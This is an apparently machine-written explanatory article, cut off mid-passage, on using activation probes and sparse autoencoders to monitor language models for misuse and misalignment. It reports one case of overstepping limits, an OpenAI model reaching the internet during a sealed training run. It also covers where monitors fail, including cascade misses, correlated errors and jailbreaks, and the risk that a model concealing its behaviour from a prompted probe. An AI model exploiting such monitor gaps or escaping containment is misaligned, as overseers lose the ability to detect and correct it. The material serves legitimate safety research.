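# Use of interpretability methods in production safety monitoring

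## What are probes and sparse autoencoders, and what counts as production use?

Interpretability research studies the computations a neural network performs to produce an answer, whereas ordinary testing examines only the answer. For years, interpretability work on large language models mainly produced research papers. By 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all described using these methods for safety, either on a model's live traffic or to investigate a model before its release. The two tools mentioned most often are activation probes and sparse autoencoders, both of which analyze a model's internal activations.

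### Activations and the linear probe

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. The last layer turns its list into a prediction of the next token. In a large model, each list holds thousands of numbers. Engineers don't assign meanings to these numbers, and a single number usually doesn't correspond to anything a person could name. The list as a whole is more informative, and a very simple tool can often extract information from it.

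Linear probes date from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image recognition. For each layer of a trained network, Alain and Bengio trained a small classifier to predict the picture's category from that layer's activations alone, leaving the network itself unchanged. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, a well-known image network, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest block. The layers rearrange information already present in the pixels into a form from which a weighted sum can pick out the category.

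A linear probe is exactly that weighted sum, squeezed into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. To compute $w \cdot x$, the probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the probe flags the text.

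Suppose a model has only three activations per token, and a probe that detects requests for attack code has the weights $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and the constant $b = -1$. A token from a suspicious request has the activations $(1.5, 0.2, 0.8)$. The weighted sum is $3.0 - 0.2 + 0.4 = 3.2$, adding the constant gives 2.2, and the sigmoid of 2.2 is 0.90. A token from another request has the activations $(0.3, 1.0, 0.4)$, which give $-1.2$ and a score of 0.23. The probe flags only the first token at a threshold of 0.5 and neither at 0.95, so whoever sets the threshold at the laboratory has to decide which mistakes to tolerate.

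To set the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, engineers collect texts labelled by whether they contain the property, run the model on them, save the activations, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Each adjustment is proportional to the error. If the second token above came from a harmful request (label 1), the error is $1 - 0.23 = 0.77$, and training adds 0.77 times the token's activations to the weights and 0.77 to the constant, both scaled by a step size. With a step size of 1, this correction raises the token's score from 0.23 to 0.63. Alain and Bengio point out that this training problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained their ordinary probes on at most 1,024 examples each.

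A monitor has to combine the scores of a prompt's many tokens into one verdict. The simplest method is to average them over the whole prompt, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) uses as one of its baselines before moving on to more complex designs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic system that keeps a running score while Claude is writing, so that it can cut off an answer midway.

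Probes appeal to companies with a great deal of traffic because they add little computation. The model already has to compute its activations to reply, so a probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each activation it reads. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Passing the same token through a separate 4-billion-parameter language model, which is small by current standards, takes about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

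A probe reads a model's activations, which only someone who runs the model can access, so an outside customer of Claude or Gemini cannot build one for those models. A probe's weights are also fitted to one particular model's activations, so the model's successor will need a new set.

### The sparse autoencoder

Training a probe requires choosing in advance which property to look for. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to avoid this step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the underlying idea as that each list of activations is approximately the sum of a few meaningful directions drawn from a very large set. If so, a network might be able to learn that set from enough activations, without labels.

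The network has two halves. The encoder takes the activations $x$ and produces a much longer list $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, one item in the learned dictionary. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the latents, $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$: each latent owns a fixed direction, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to how strongly each latent is active. Training minimises

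$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes feature activations and so makes them sparse.

The three-number model shows how. Take the suspicious token again, $x = (1.5, 0.2, 0.8)$, and a dictionary of six directions. Three of them are simply the three axes, and a fourth points along $(0.88, 0.12, 0.46)$. The axes can rebuild the token perfectly, with latents of 1.5, 0.2 and 0.8 and a total activity of 2.5. The slanted direction alone, at strength 1.7, gives $(1.50, 0.20, 0.78)$, which is slightly off, with a squared error below 0.001, but its total activity is only 1.7. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the first solution costs 0.25 and the second about 0.17. So training prefers one latent that nearly fits over three that fit exactly. (The directions usually have a fixed length. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues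 explain, the network could dodge the charge by shrinking the latents and stretching the directions to match.)

Real dictionaries are far larger. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the papers that brought the method to language models, used activations from Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. Two years later, Kantamneni and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders with up to about a million latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B, which has 9 billion parameters. Many newer versions drop the penalty on activity and keep only the most active latents for each token, usually 32 to 150 according to Barez and colleagues.

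At this point a latent is still only a number with a direction attached. To label it, researchers gather the texts on which it is most active and look for what those texts have in common, a job they now usually give to another language model. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the eight latents that best separated sentences with the phrase from those without it. One description was about mentions of living rooms, but another was about objects and materials in scientific experiments. Either that latent had picked up a coincidental pattern in the data or the description was wrong, and it isn't obvious from the label which. Such labels are guesses, and anyone who relies on one has to check it.

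Sparse autoencoders have other weaknesses, such as latents that never activate or that duplicate each other. But unlike probes, they do not need a named target or labelled examples of it, and they can find concepts that no one thought to look for. Barez and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders for open-ended discovery, and consider linear probes and other supervised methods more direct once the target is known.

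A linear probe can also use a sparse autoencoder's latents as inputs instead of the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. In principle, a person can interpret these inputs, but the method did not beat ordinary probes.

### Three jobs that look alike

"Monitoring a model for safety" can mean several things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

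Misuse monitoring checks live traffic for users seeking harmful help, such as with making a nerve agent or breaking into a company's network. The kinds of misuse are specific enough to name, and experts can label examples of them. The monitor must flag a request within seconds if the system is to withhold the answer. The difficulty is distinguishing harmful requests from similar harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues note that requests for cyberattacks closely resemble requests from people who defend networks, and somewhat resemble everyday programming questions.

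Misalignment monitoring looks for deception, unauthorised action or cheating on a task by the model, whether or not the user has done anything wrong. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal traffic, which uses activation probes as the first of several layers. Labelled examples are harder to get for misalignment because real cases are few, and the kinds that worry people most may not have been recorded yet.

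An alignment audit is an investigation of a model, usually before release, for hidden goals or bad dispositions. Investigators don't have to keep up with live traffic, so they have days or weeks to follow leads by hand. A false lead wastes an afternoon, whereas a false alarm in a live misuse monitor can block a paying customer's work. Sparse autoencoders suit audits better than live monitoring because they can point to problems investigators weren't looking for, but do so unreliably. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* makes a similar distinction between observing models during training and deployment and using AI agents to deliberately provoke misbehaviour. It adds fixed test sets as another kind of evidence.

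### Four degrees of uptake

The word "production" is elastic. A detector may be good enough for production, or have seen production data, or be running in production, and announcements do not always make clear which. It helps to keep four degrees apart:

1. *A research result.* Someone has shown on collected test data that the method works.
2. *A shadow deployment.* The detector runs on real traffic and records its verdicts, but nobody acts on them.
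3. *A live system.* The detector's verdicts have effects: the system blocks an answer, calls in a costlier check or alerts a person.
4. *A tool whose finding changed a decision.* Because of what the tool found, people at the laboratory did something they would otherwise not have done, such as stopping a training run, retraining a model or holding back a release.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) is an example of a research result. It reports that probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B performed about as well as medium-sized language models at the same monitoring task. According to its appendix, a real monitoring system would look very different from the experiment.

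In a shadow deployment, Cunningham and colleagues ran their detector on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and counted what it would have refused. They call the system "production-grade", which is a claim about its quality. The trial shows how the detector behaves on real users' questions, which no test set can fully do, but it doesn't by itself establish that the detector has ever stopped one.

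Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini. This is the developer's own account. The error rates in their paper are for similar probes and come from test sets, some of them built from samples of user traffic, rather than from live use.

The last degree is the hardest to establish. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's models reached the internet during a training run that should have been sealed off. The company's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report on the company's account. A monitoring finding clearly changed a decision, but the system uses probes in its first layer and language models that read text in later layers,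 and the report does not credit the detection to the probes. The incident is therefore a success for layered monitoring, but it leaves open whether interpretability contributed.

Tools don't have to move through these degrees in order. A tool used in an audit can change a release decision without ever running on live traffic, and a live probe may run for years without producing a result that changes its owners' plans.

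### Why live monitors come in stages

A detector with low error rates can still be useless on its own because harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and that a probe catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The probe would flag 95 harmful exchanges and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one in a thousand flagged exchanges would be harmful. If the system refused every flagged exchange, almost all of its refusals would be mistakes.

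A second detector could then check only what the probe has flagged. We assume that it has the same error rates as the probe and that its errors are independent of the probe's.

| | Exchanges it must read | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 10,000,000 | 95 | about 100,000 | about 0.1% |
| Second stage, after the probe | about 100,000 | about 90 | about 1,000 | about 8% |

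False alarms fall by a factor of a hundred, but there are five more misses. The second detector processes only 1% of the traffic, so it can use a hundred times as much compute per exchange as a detector that processes all of it, for the same total. It is often a prompted classifier, which is a language model instructed to classify a text as harmful or not. A cascade is this arrangement, in which a detector that uses little compute selects the traffic for one that uses more.

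Before any test, the odds that an exchange is harmful are about 1 to 100,000. If a detector flags 95% of harmful exchanges and 1% of harmless ones, a flag multiplies those odds by $0.95 / 0.01 = 95$, raising them to about 1 to 1,050. A second, independent flag multiplies them by 95 again, to give about 1 to 11.

Computer security has long had this problem. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper on the upkeep of detection rules, credits the researcher Axelsson with the basic result that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when intrusions are very rare. It also cites measurements from a working security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks, or about two to thirteen a day. Nearly half of the alerts correctly matched activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason. A similar problem arises with the network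 defender whose question looks like an attacker's.

The table's figures depend on the assumption that the two detectors make independent mistakes. If the second detector made exactly the same mistakes as the probe, it would pass along all 100,000 false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, warns that this often happens to some degree when both stages are the same language model with different prompts. A probe followed by a text classifier may do better, because the two work from different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempts by hired testers to get past Claude's safeguards, the scores of a probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers. But the probe and the classifier are still not fully independent, so a real cascade will leave more false alarms than the table's multiplication predicts.

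Designers also have to decide which exchanges the first stage passes on for further checks. Cunningham and colleagues use a single threshold and set it low, since a flag at this stage only leads to a closer check. In their month of shadow deployment, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, counting both correct and mistaken refusals. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The probe clears everything below the lower one, flags everything above the upper one, and sends the cases in between to a language model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* instead fixes the share of traffic that the more compute-intensive monitor can read, and sends it the cases where the probe is least certain.

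In each design, no later stage reads a harmful exchange that the probe confidently clears. In the example, the 5 exchanges in 100 that the probe missed stay missed however good the second detector is. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's misalignment monitor has a partial remedy. The company tunes its probes to miss little and accepts many false alarms. It also passes on a random 5% of unflagged traffic, because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect previously unseen forms of misalignment.

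## Why did some researchers move from sparse autoencoders to probes in 2025?

The first stage of each cascade described above is an activation probe, a technique from 2016. Through 2023 and 2024, much of the interpretability field focused instead on sparse autoencoders. Opinion shifted in early 2025, when several groups tested both methods on the same detection tasks and found that probes, which are older and simpler, usually performed better.

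### What researchers hoped for in 2023 and 2024

The first sparse autoencoders for language models worked on small networks and produced latents that people could name, such as ones for DNA sequences and legal terms. In 2024, Anthropic trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind published a large set called Gemma Scope for its open Gemma 2 models. At their most ambitious, researchers hoped that the latents would be the concepts the model itself uses. Someone with a complete list of those concepts could check whether a latent for a concept such as deception was active while the model answered a question.

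This hope was hard to test because nobody knows which concepts a language model uses. Most papers instead reported how closely an autoencoder rebuilt the activations from a given number of latents. Kantamneni and colleagues objected that these figures don't necessarily reflect understanding, and that a useful tool should beat existing methods at a real task. Anthropic researchers reported one encouraging result in October 2024. Their classifiers for biology-related misuse performed slightly better when trained on latents than on raw activations, though they used only one dataset.

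### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published research notes titled *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders could ever help with a task as hard as detecting deception, they should already make some easier task possible or more efficient. They looked for a task that had a clear measure of success, that other people cared about, and on which they thought sparse autoencoders had an advantage.

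The team chose to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts included a jailbreak, which is text added to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The label depended on what the user wanted, so a harmful prompt was still labeled harmful even when the jailbreak worked. The team also included harmless prompts that look alarming, such as one that asks how many words a dangerous request contains.

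To test generalisation, the team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts with four jailbreaks and two harmless disguises. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with two jailbreaks and two disguises that were absent from the training data.

The team expected linear probes to do better on familiar prompts and sparse autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar ones, because linear probes can overfit more easily. A linear probe gives a weight to each of thousands of activations, so it can fit any regularity in its training data, including accidental ones. A probe limited to a handful of sparse autoencoder latents has fewer ways to do that. If harmful intent combines a few simpler concepts, such as danger and violence, and each has its own latent, the smaller probe should find those latents and keep working when the jailbreak changes.

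The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. A probe using a single latent could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents could, and it handled new prompts of the familiar kind, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar set, where the team had expected it to do better.

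Smith and colleagues suspected that their comparison had been unfair to the autoencoders, which had been trained on ordinary text rather than conversations. Further training on chats closed only about half of the gap. They also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered performance by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar set, or 0.039 with the chat-trained version. The reconstruction had therefore lost information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts. If those losses are in AUROC, like the team's other scores, the 0.048 drop means that the share of harmful–harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from about one in a thousand to about one in twenty.

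The team found a likely flaw in its original argument while cleaning the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. A sparse probe uses whichever latents best separate the training data, even if one of them represents an accidental pattern. The team listed other possible causes. The dictionary may lack some of the directions that make up harmful intent, or harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have underperformed.

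The question-mark episode also counts in favour of sparse autoencoders, because the team doubted that it would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. It corrected the data before comparing the methods, so the linear probes benefited too. The result also calls for caution because the linear probe scored 0.999, so sparse autoencoders could do little better than match it.

After this work the team stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, and said that the field was probably over-invested in them. Smith and colleagues wrote that the probing result alone would not have been enough to justify this decision. Other groups had reported similarly disappointing results when they used sparse autoencoders to remove knowledge from a model or to steer its behaviour, and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had found linear probes better at detecting deception. The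 team still expected sparse autoencoders to be useful for exploring unexplained failures and for finding faults in datasets, and said it might return to the research if someone solved the main problems. Probes had done better than the team expected on a seemingly complex task, and it predicted that developers could already use them to monitor frontier models with little compute.

### The same question on 113 datasets

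Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks to test whether the result held more widely. The tasks ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the team ran them mainly on Gemma 2 9B. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this paper and the DeepMind notes, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

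The comparison simulates an engineer choosing among methods. The engineer trains five standard classifiers on the raw activations, including logistic regression (the ordinary linear probe) and small neural networks, picks the one that does best on validation data, and records its score on separate test data. The engineer then repeats the procedure with sparse-autoencoder probes added to the options. If these probes offer an advantage over the standard classifiers, the test score should go up.

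With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. An extra option can lower the score because it sometimes looks best on the validation data by luck. This was no great surprise, since the authors expected any advantage to appear when a good ordinary probe is hard to train. They tried four such conditions:

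- *Scarce data:* between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- *Imbalance:* one class makes up as little as 5% of the examples.
- *Noisy labels:* up to half of the training labels are flipped.
- *Distribution shift:* eight tasks where the test texts differ from the training texts, for example because they are in another language.

In the first three conditions, sparse autoencoders gave no average improvement at any setting. Under distribution shift, they often did worse than logistic regression. In the "living room" task from the previous section, for example, one latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase in English almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all, a limitation the label did not indicate.

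The paper also explains how a researcher could come away with the opposite conclusion. When each probe read only the last token of a text, sparse-autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of the datasets. The authors then let them use every token, by taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. This is called max-pooling, and it suits latents well, since a latent is usually zero and one high value can mean that its concept came up somewhere. The win rate jumped to 19.6%. But the linear probes in that comparison were still reading one token. Max-pooling raw activations works poorly, because a single activation has no meaning of its own, so the authors gave the ordinary side a better way to read the whole text, an attention probe:

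$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}$$

$x_t$ is the list of activations for token $t$. Training sets two lists of numbers, $v$, which gives each token a score, and $q$, which determines how much each token counts. Suppose a text has three tokens with scores $v \cdot x_t$ of $-1$, 4 and $-1$, and values of $q \cdot x_t$ of 0, 3 and 0. The middle token then gets 91% of the weight, and the weighted average of the scores is about 3.5, compared with 0.7 for a plain average. When attention probes were among the options, the sparse autoencoders' win rate dropped to 8.7%.

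A latent for ungrammatical text similarly helped the researchers find errors in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. The majority vote of three language models differed from the dataset's labels on a quarter of 1,000 sampled sentences. The researchers later found that logistic regression pointed to the same kind of error, although the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. They also compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Reconstruction had improved over that period, but performance on these detection tasks showed no statistically significant improvement.

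### Where sparse-autoencoder probes have won

The strongest contrary evidence from a frontier laboratory came a month after the DeepMind notes, in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025). Tillman and Mossing worked at OpenAI with a version of GPT-4o. They trained an autoencoder with about 512,000 latents on 136 billion tokens, then trained it further on chats. They tested probes on harassment, violence, the sentiment of film reviews, and false answers to obscure factual questions.

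Max-pooled latents generally beat a linear probe on the last token. Sentiment was the exception when training data was scarce, probably because the last token already summed up the review. The method also adds little computation in use, because the monitor needs to compute only the 1,000 most relevant latents. That takes a thousand weighted sums per token, compared with one for a linear probe, but far less computation than running a second language model.

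The same study found that another method, prompted probing, needed fewer labelled examples. The engineer adds a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, runs the model on both, and applies a linear probe to the activations at the end. The question apparently makes the model gather the relevant information in one place. Because this requires another run of the model, Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probing when computation is available during monitoring, and sparse autoencoders when it is not but the developer has the resources to train one beforehand. Combining the two methods did not substantially improve results.

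They also worry that in prompted probing, a model asked to examine its own output could in principle recognise the question and conceal its behaviour. The model doesn't see such a question when a probe reads only the activations from the original run.

Several things limit the case for sparse autoencoders here. Tillman and Mossing did not test attention probes, which had removed more than half of the sparse autoencoders' wins in the 113-dataset study. Part of the advantage may therefore again come from comparing probes that read the whole text with probes that don't. In two of four tests of distribution shift, the sparse-autoencoder probes generalised worse than last-token probes that scored the same on familiar data. Tillman and Mossing also report that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for content moderation on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly beat every method they tried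 on the moderation tasks.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), written with Rakuten employees, also reports a live use at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and services, so it is describing its own product, and no outside group appears to have checked the account.

The system looks for personal information in messages to Rakuten's AI agents so that the company can filter it out before further processing. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B reads each message alongside the larger model that talks to the customer. An autoencoder with 32,768 latents takes the activations from a middle layer of the Llama model, not from the larger one. A classifier then uses the latents to mark each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

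For privacy reasons, the engineers couldn't train the detector on customers' messages, so they generated artificial ones. This caused a large distribution shift from the start, and the detector also had to process messages in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 supports poorly. Goodfire reports that, on real messages, the probes on latents missed less personal information than either probes on raw activations or attention probes. The DeepMind team found the opposite under distribution shift.

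Goodfire offers possible reasons for the difference. The shift may have been larger than in earlier studies, the dictionary was smaller relative to the model's activations, and the task was to label individual tokens rather than whole prompts. Language probably matters too, since the latents had no advantage on English-only data in the company's own tests. The notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with two Goodfire employees, list personal information among the tasks where latents sometimes do worse than raw activations.

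The report's most striking figures compare the probe with language models asked to do the same task. The probe reached an F1 score of 96%, whereas the same Llama model reached 51% when the engineers asked it to find the personal information. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true items found.) Larger models did about as well as the probe, but GPT-5 Mini cost 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 cost 500 times as much. These are good reasons to read activations, but Goodfire acknowledges that ordinary probes have the cost advantage too.

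A fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, did as well as the latents when a detection had to match an item's exact boundaries, and better when half of the item was enough. Goodfire argues that probes are easier to extend because engineers can add one for a new kind of information without retraining the rest. This may well be a good reason for a company with dozens of rules to enforce to choose probes.

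Rakuten's filter counts as a live system here because its output changes what happens to a message. But its purpose is to protect privacy at a company that uses language models, not to monitor for dangerous misuse or misalignment at one that builds frontier models. No frontier laboratory appears to have disclosed a live safety monitor built on a sparse autoencoder. The systems that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have described use activation probes, even though OpenAI's own researchers had found a use for sparse autoencoder latents.

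### Discovery and the random baselines

Defenders of sparse autoencoders make a more basic objection, which is that all these comparisons test detection, while the tool's main strength is discovery. Even an autoencoder that captured every concept in the model perfectly could perform worse than a probe if the target is a mixture of many concepts or depends on where the labelers drew the line. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even the model's true concepts might help a probe only a little. On this view, researchers should use an autoencoder's latents to suggest a target and then train a probe to detect it.

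The studies partly support this. Both teams found flaws in their data by looking at sparse autoencoder latents. Ordinary probes could find some of the same flaws, but each probe yields only one direction. A sparse autoencoder provides many separate patterns, and public tools already exist for browsing them.

The discovery argument, however, depends on the latents corresponding to something real in the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. First, they drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made artificial activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time. They then trained four leading autoencoder designs on these activations and checked how many of the known directions each had recovered.

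In the more realistic version, where some directions occurred far more often than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, keeps a fixed number of latents for every example. It recovered 43% of the true directions in this version and 99.9% in a simpler version where all directions were equally common.

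An autoencoder can miss most of the directions and still score well on reconstruction because a small share of directions accounts for most occurrences. In this experiment, the most common direction occurred about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. The distribution used implies that the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all occurrences. The autoencoders were trained for reconstruction, so they learned the common directions and left out the rare ones. This is a problem for safety work because the concepts an investigator most wants to discover may rarely be active.

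The second test used real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The true features in these activations are unknown, so the researchers compared normally trained autoencoders with three versions whose training was restricted. The frozen decoder version kept each latent's direction fixed at a random value. The soft-frozen decoder version let the directions move, but only within a limited angle of their random starting points. The frozen encoder version kept the weights that decide when a latent becomes active at their random values. If the usual scores reflect real discoveries, the normally trained autoencoders should score much higher than the restricted ones.

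| Score on Gemma 2 2B | Normal training | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy of the best single latent as a probe | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Success at editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match normal autoencoders. Random directions scored 0.69 on single-latent probing, where guessing gives 0.50. That is a reason for caution about what such probing measures, because with tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with a concept by chance. The researchers also had a language model describe latents and then test the descriptions. The soft-frozen baseline scored 0.88 there, compared with 0.90 for normal training.

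However, no single baseline matches normal training on every row of the table, and the fully random directions do much worse at editing. Across the models and layers tested, normal training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than its name suggests, because its directions can move up to 37 degrees from their starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). This allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction learned from the data.

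Other work supports the findings of the sanity checks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, often get interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues argue mathematically that standard autoencoders generally shrink or lose true features except in extreme cases, and they propose a reweighted version to address this.

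Korznikov and colleagues describe their paper as a criticism of how the field evaluates sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict against them. That seems right, and it is compatible with a weaker form of the discovery argument. An investigator who finds a suspicious latent can check it by other means, so a dictionary that misses many features can still be useful. But the absence of a latent for deception would be poor evidence that the model isn't deceptive.

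### The "pragmatic" turn and its critics

By the end of 2025, the DeepMind team had turned its experience into a general policy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), it said it had moved away from the ambitious aim of reverse-engineering models and would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe. It would choose the problems best suited to its skills and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real problem. The team still sees a place for curiosity-driven research, but recommends limiting the time spent on it and ending with a proxy task to check whether the findings hold up.

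The policy includes a rule that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls "method minimalism". Researchers should start with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model, reading its chain of thought or training a probe, and design something more complex only when those fail. Under this rule, researchers who can already name what they are looking for would use a sparse autoencoder only after simpler methods had failed. Nanda, who leads the team, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) also pointed to Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where the simple method of adding a direction to the activations had worked better than complex methods.

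One critic replied with a blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. It argues that interpretability research has overhead that black-box methods avoid, yet under the new policy it has to beat those methods on their own measures. It predicts that the projects that improve a score will survive, whether or not they help anyone understand the model better. The critic doubts that a field can pursue both aims at once and expects the more measurable one to crowd out the other.

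The risk is real for research whose benefits may take years to arrive. The DeepMind team accepts that risk because it spent a long time improving reconstruction scores that turned out to be poor indicators of usefulness, which a proxy task would have revealed sooner. The objection applies much less to live monitoring, because a monitor has a defined job, error rates and a computing bill. An engineer who has to stop a request for attack code within seconds can use a probe that works without knowing why it works.

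## How did Google make probes work on Gemini's traffic?

A probe that works on short test prompts can fail on real ones. A Gemini prompt can run to a million tokens, for example when a programmer pastes in several code repositories along with a question. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that standard probes trained on short prompts miss almost every harmful request in prompts that long. Most of their paper is about fixing this.

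### The task and the test data

The team wanted to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but the team considers current training methods too easy to get around, so it adds a monitor that reads the prompt. A second language model could do this, but one about as capable as the first could double the cost of each reply.

Google also wants Gemini to keep answering most questions about security. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a safety assessment of a later model, Gemini should refuse to give concrete help with an attack. It should still analyse publicly known vulnerabilities, discuss defensive coding, and answer general questions about offensive techniques if they have no specific target and the answer is easy to find online. A student who asks how the 2017 breach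 of the credit agency Equifax worked should get an answer, although an attacker might use many of the same words.

The probes read activations from one layer, halfway through the model. The training set was small, with 3,175 examples, only 41 of them conversations with several turns, and none of them long. The team then tested the probes on nine kinds of prompt, several of which were missing from the training data:

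| Test set | Correct verdict | Same kind in the training data? | Same kind used to set the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Harmless | Yes | Yes |
| Short security questions | Harmless | Yes | No |
| Security conversations with several turns | Harmless | Yes | No |
| Ordinary long prompts | Harmless | No | No |
| Short attack requests | Harmful | Yes | Yes |
| Attack conversations with several turns | Harmful | Yes | No |
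| Long prompts with an attack request | Harmful | No | No |
| Known jailbreaks | Harmful | No | No |
| Attack requests rewritten by a language model | Harmful | No | No |

Even when the training and test sets contain the same kind of prompt, the prompts come from different sources. The ordinary training prompts include traffic from one Google product, while the test set uses traffic from another and consists only of coding prompts. The ordinary prompts used to set the threshold contain no coding. These differences make the test harder, and probably closer to real use, than the usual method of splitting a single dataset at random. However, the team created the long prompts artificially, by surrounding short requests with code until they came close to Gemini's length limit. The harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens, which is probably much longer than most real prompts.

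To choose a threshold and to compare detectors, the team combined the error rates into one number:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

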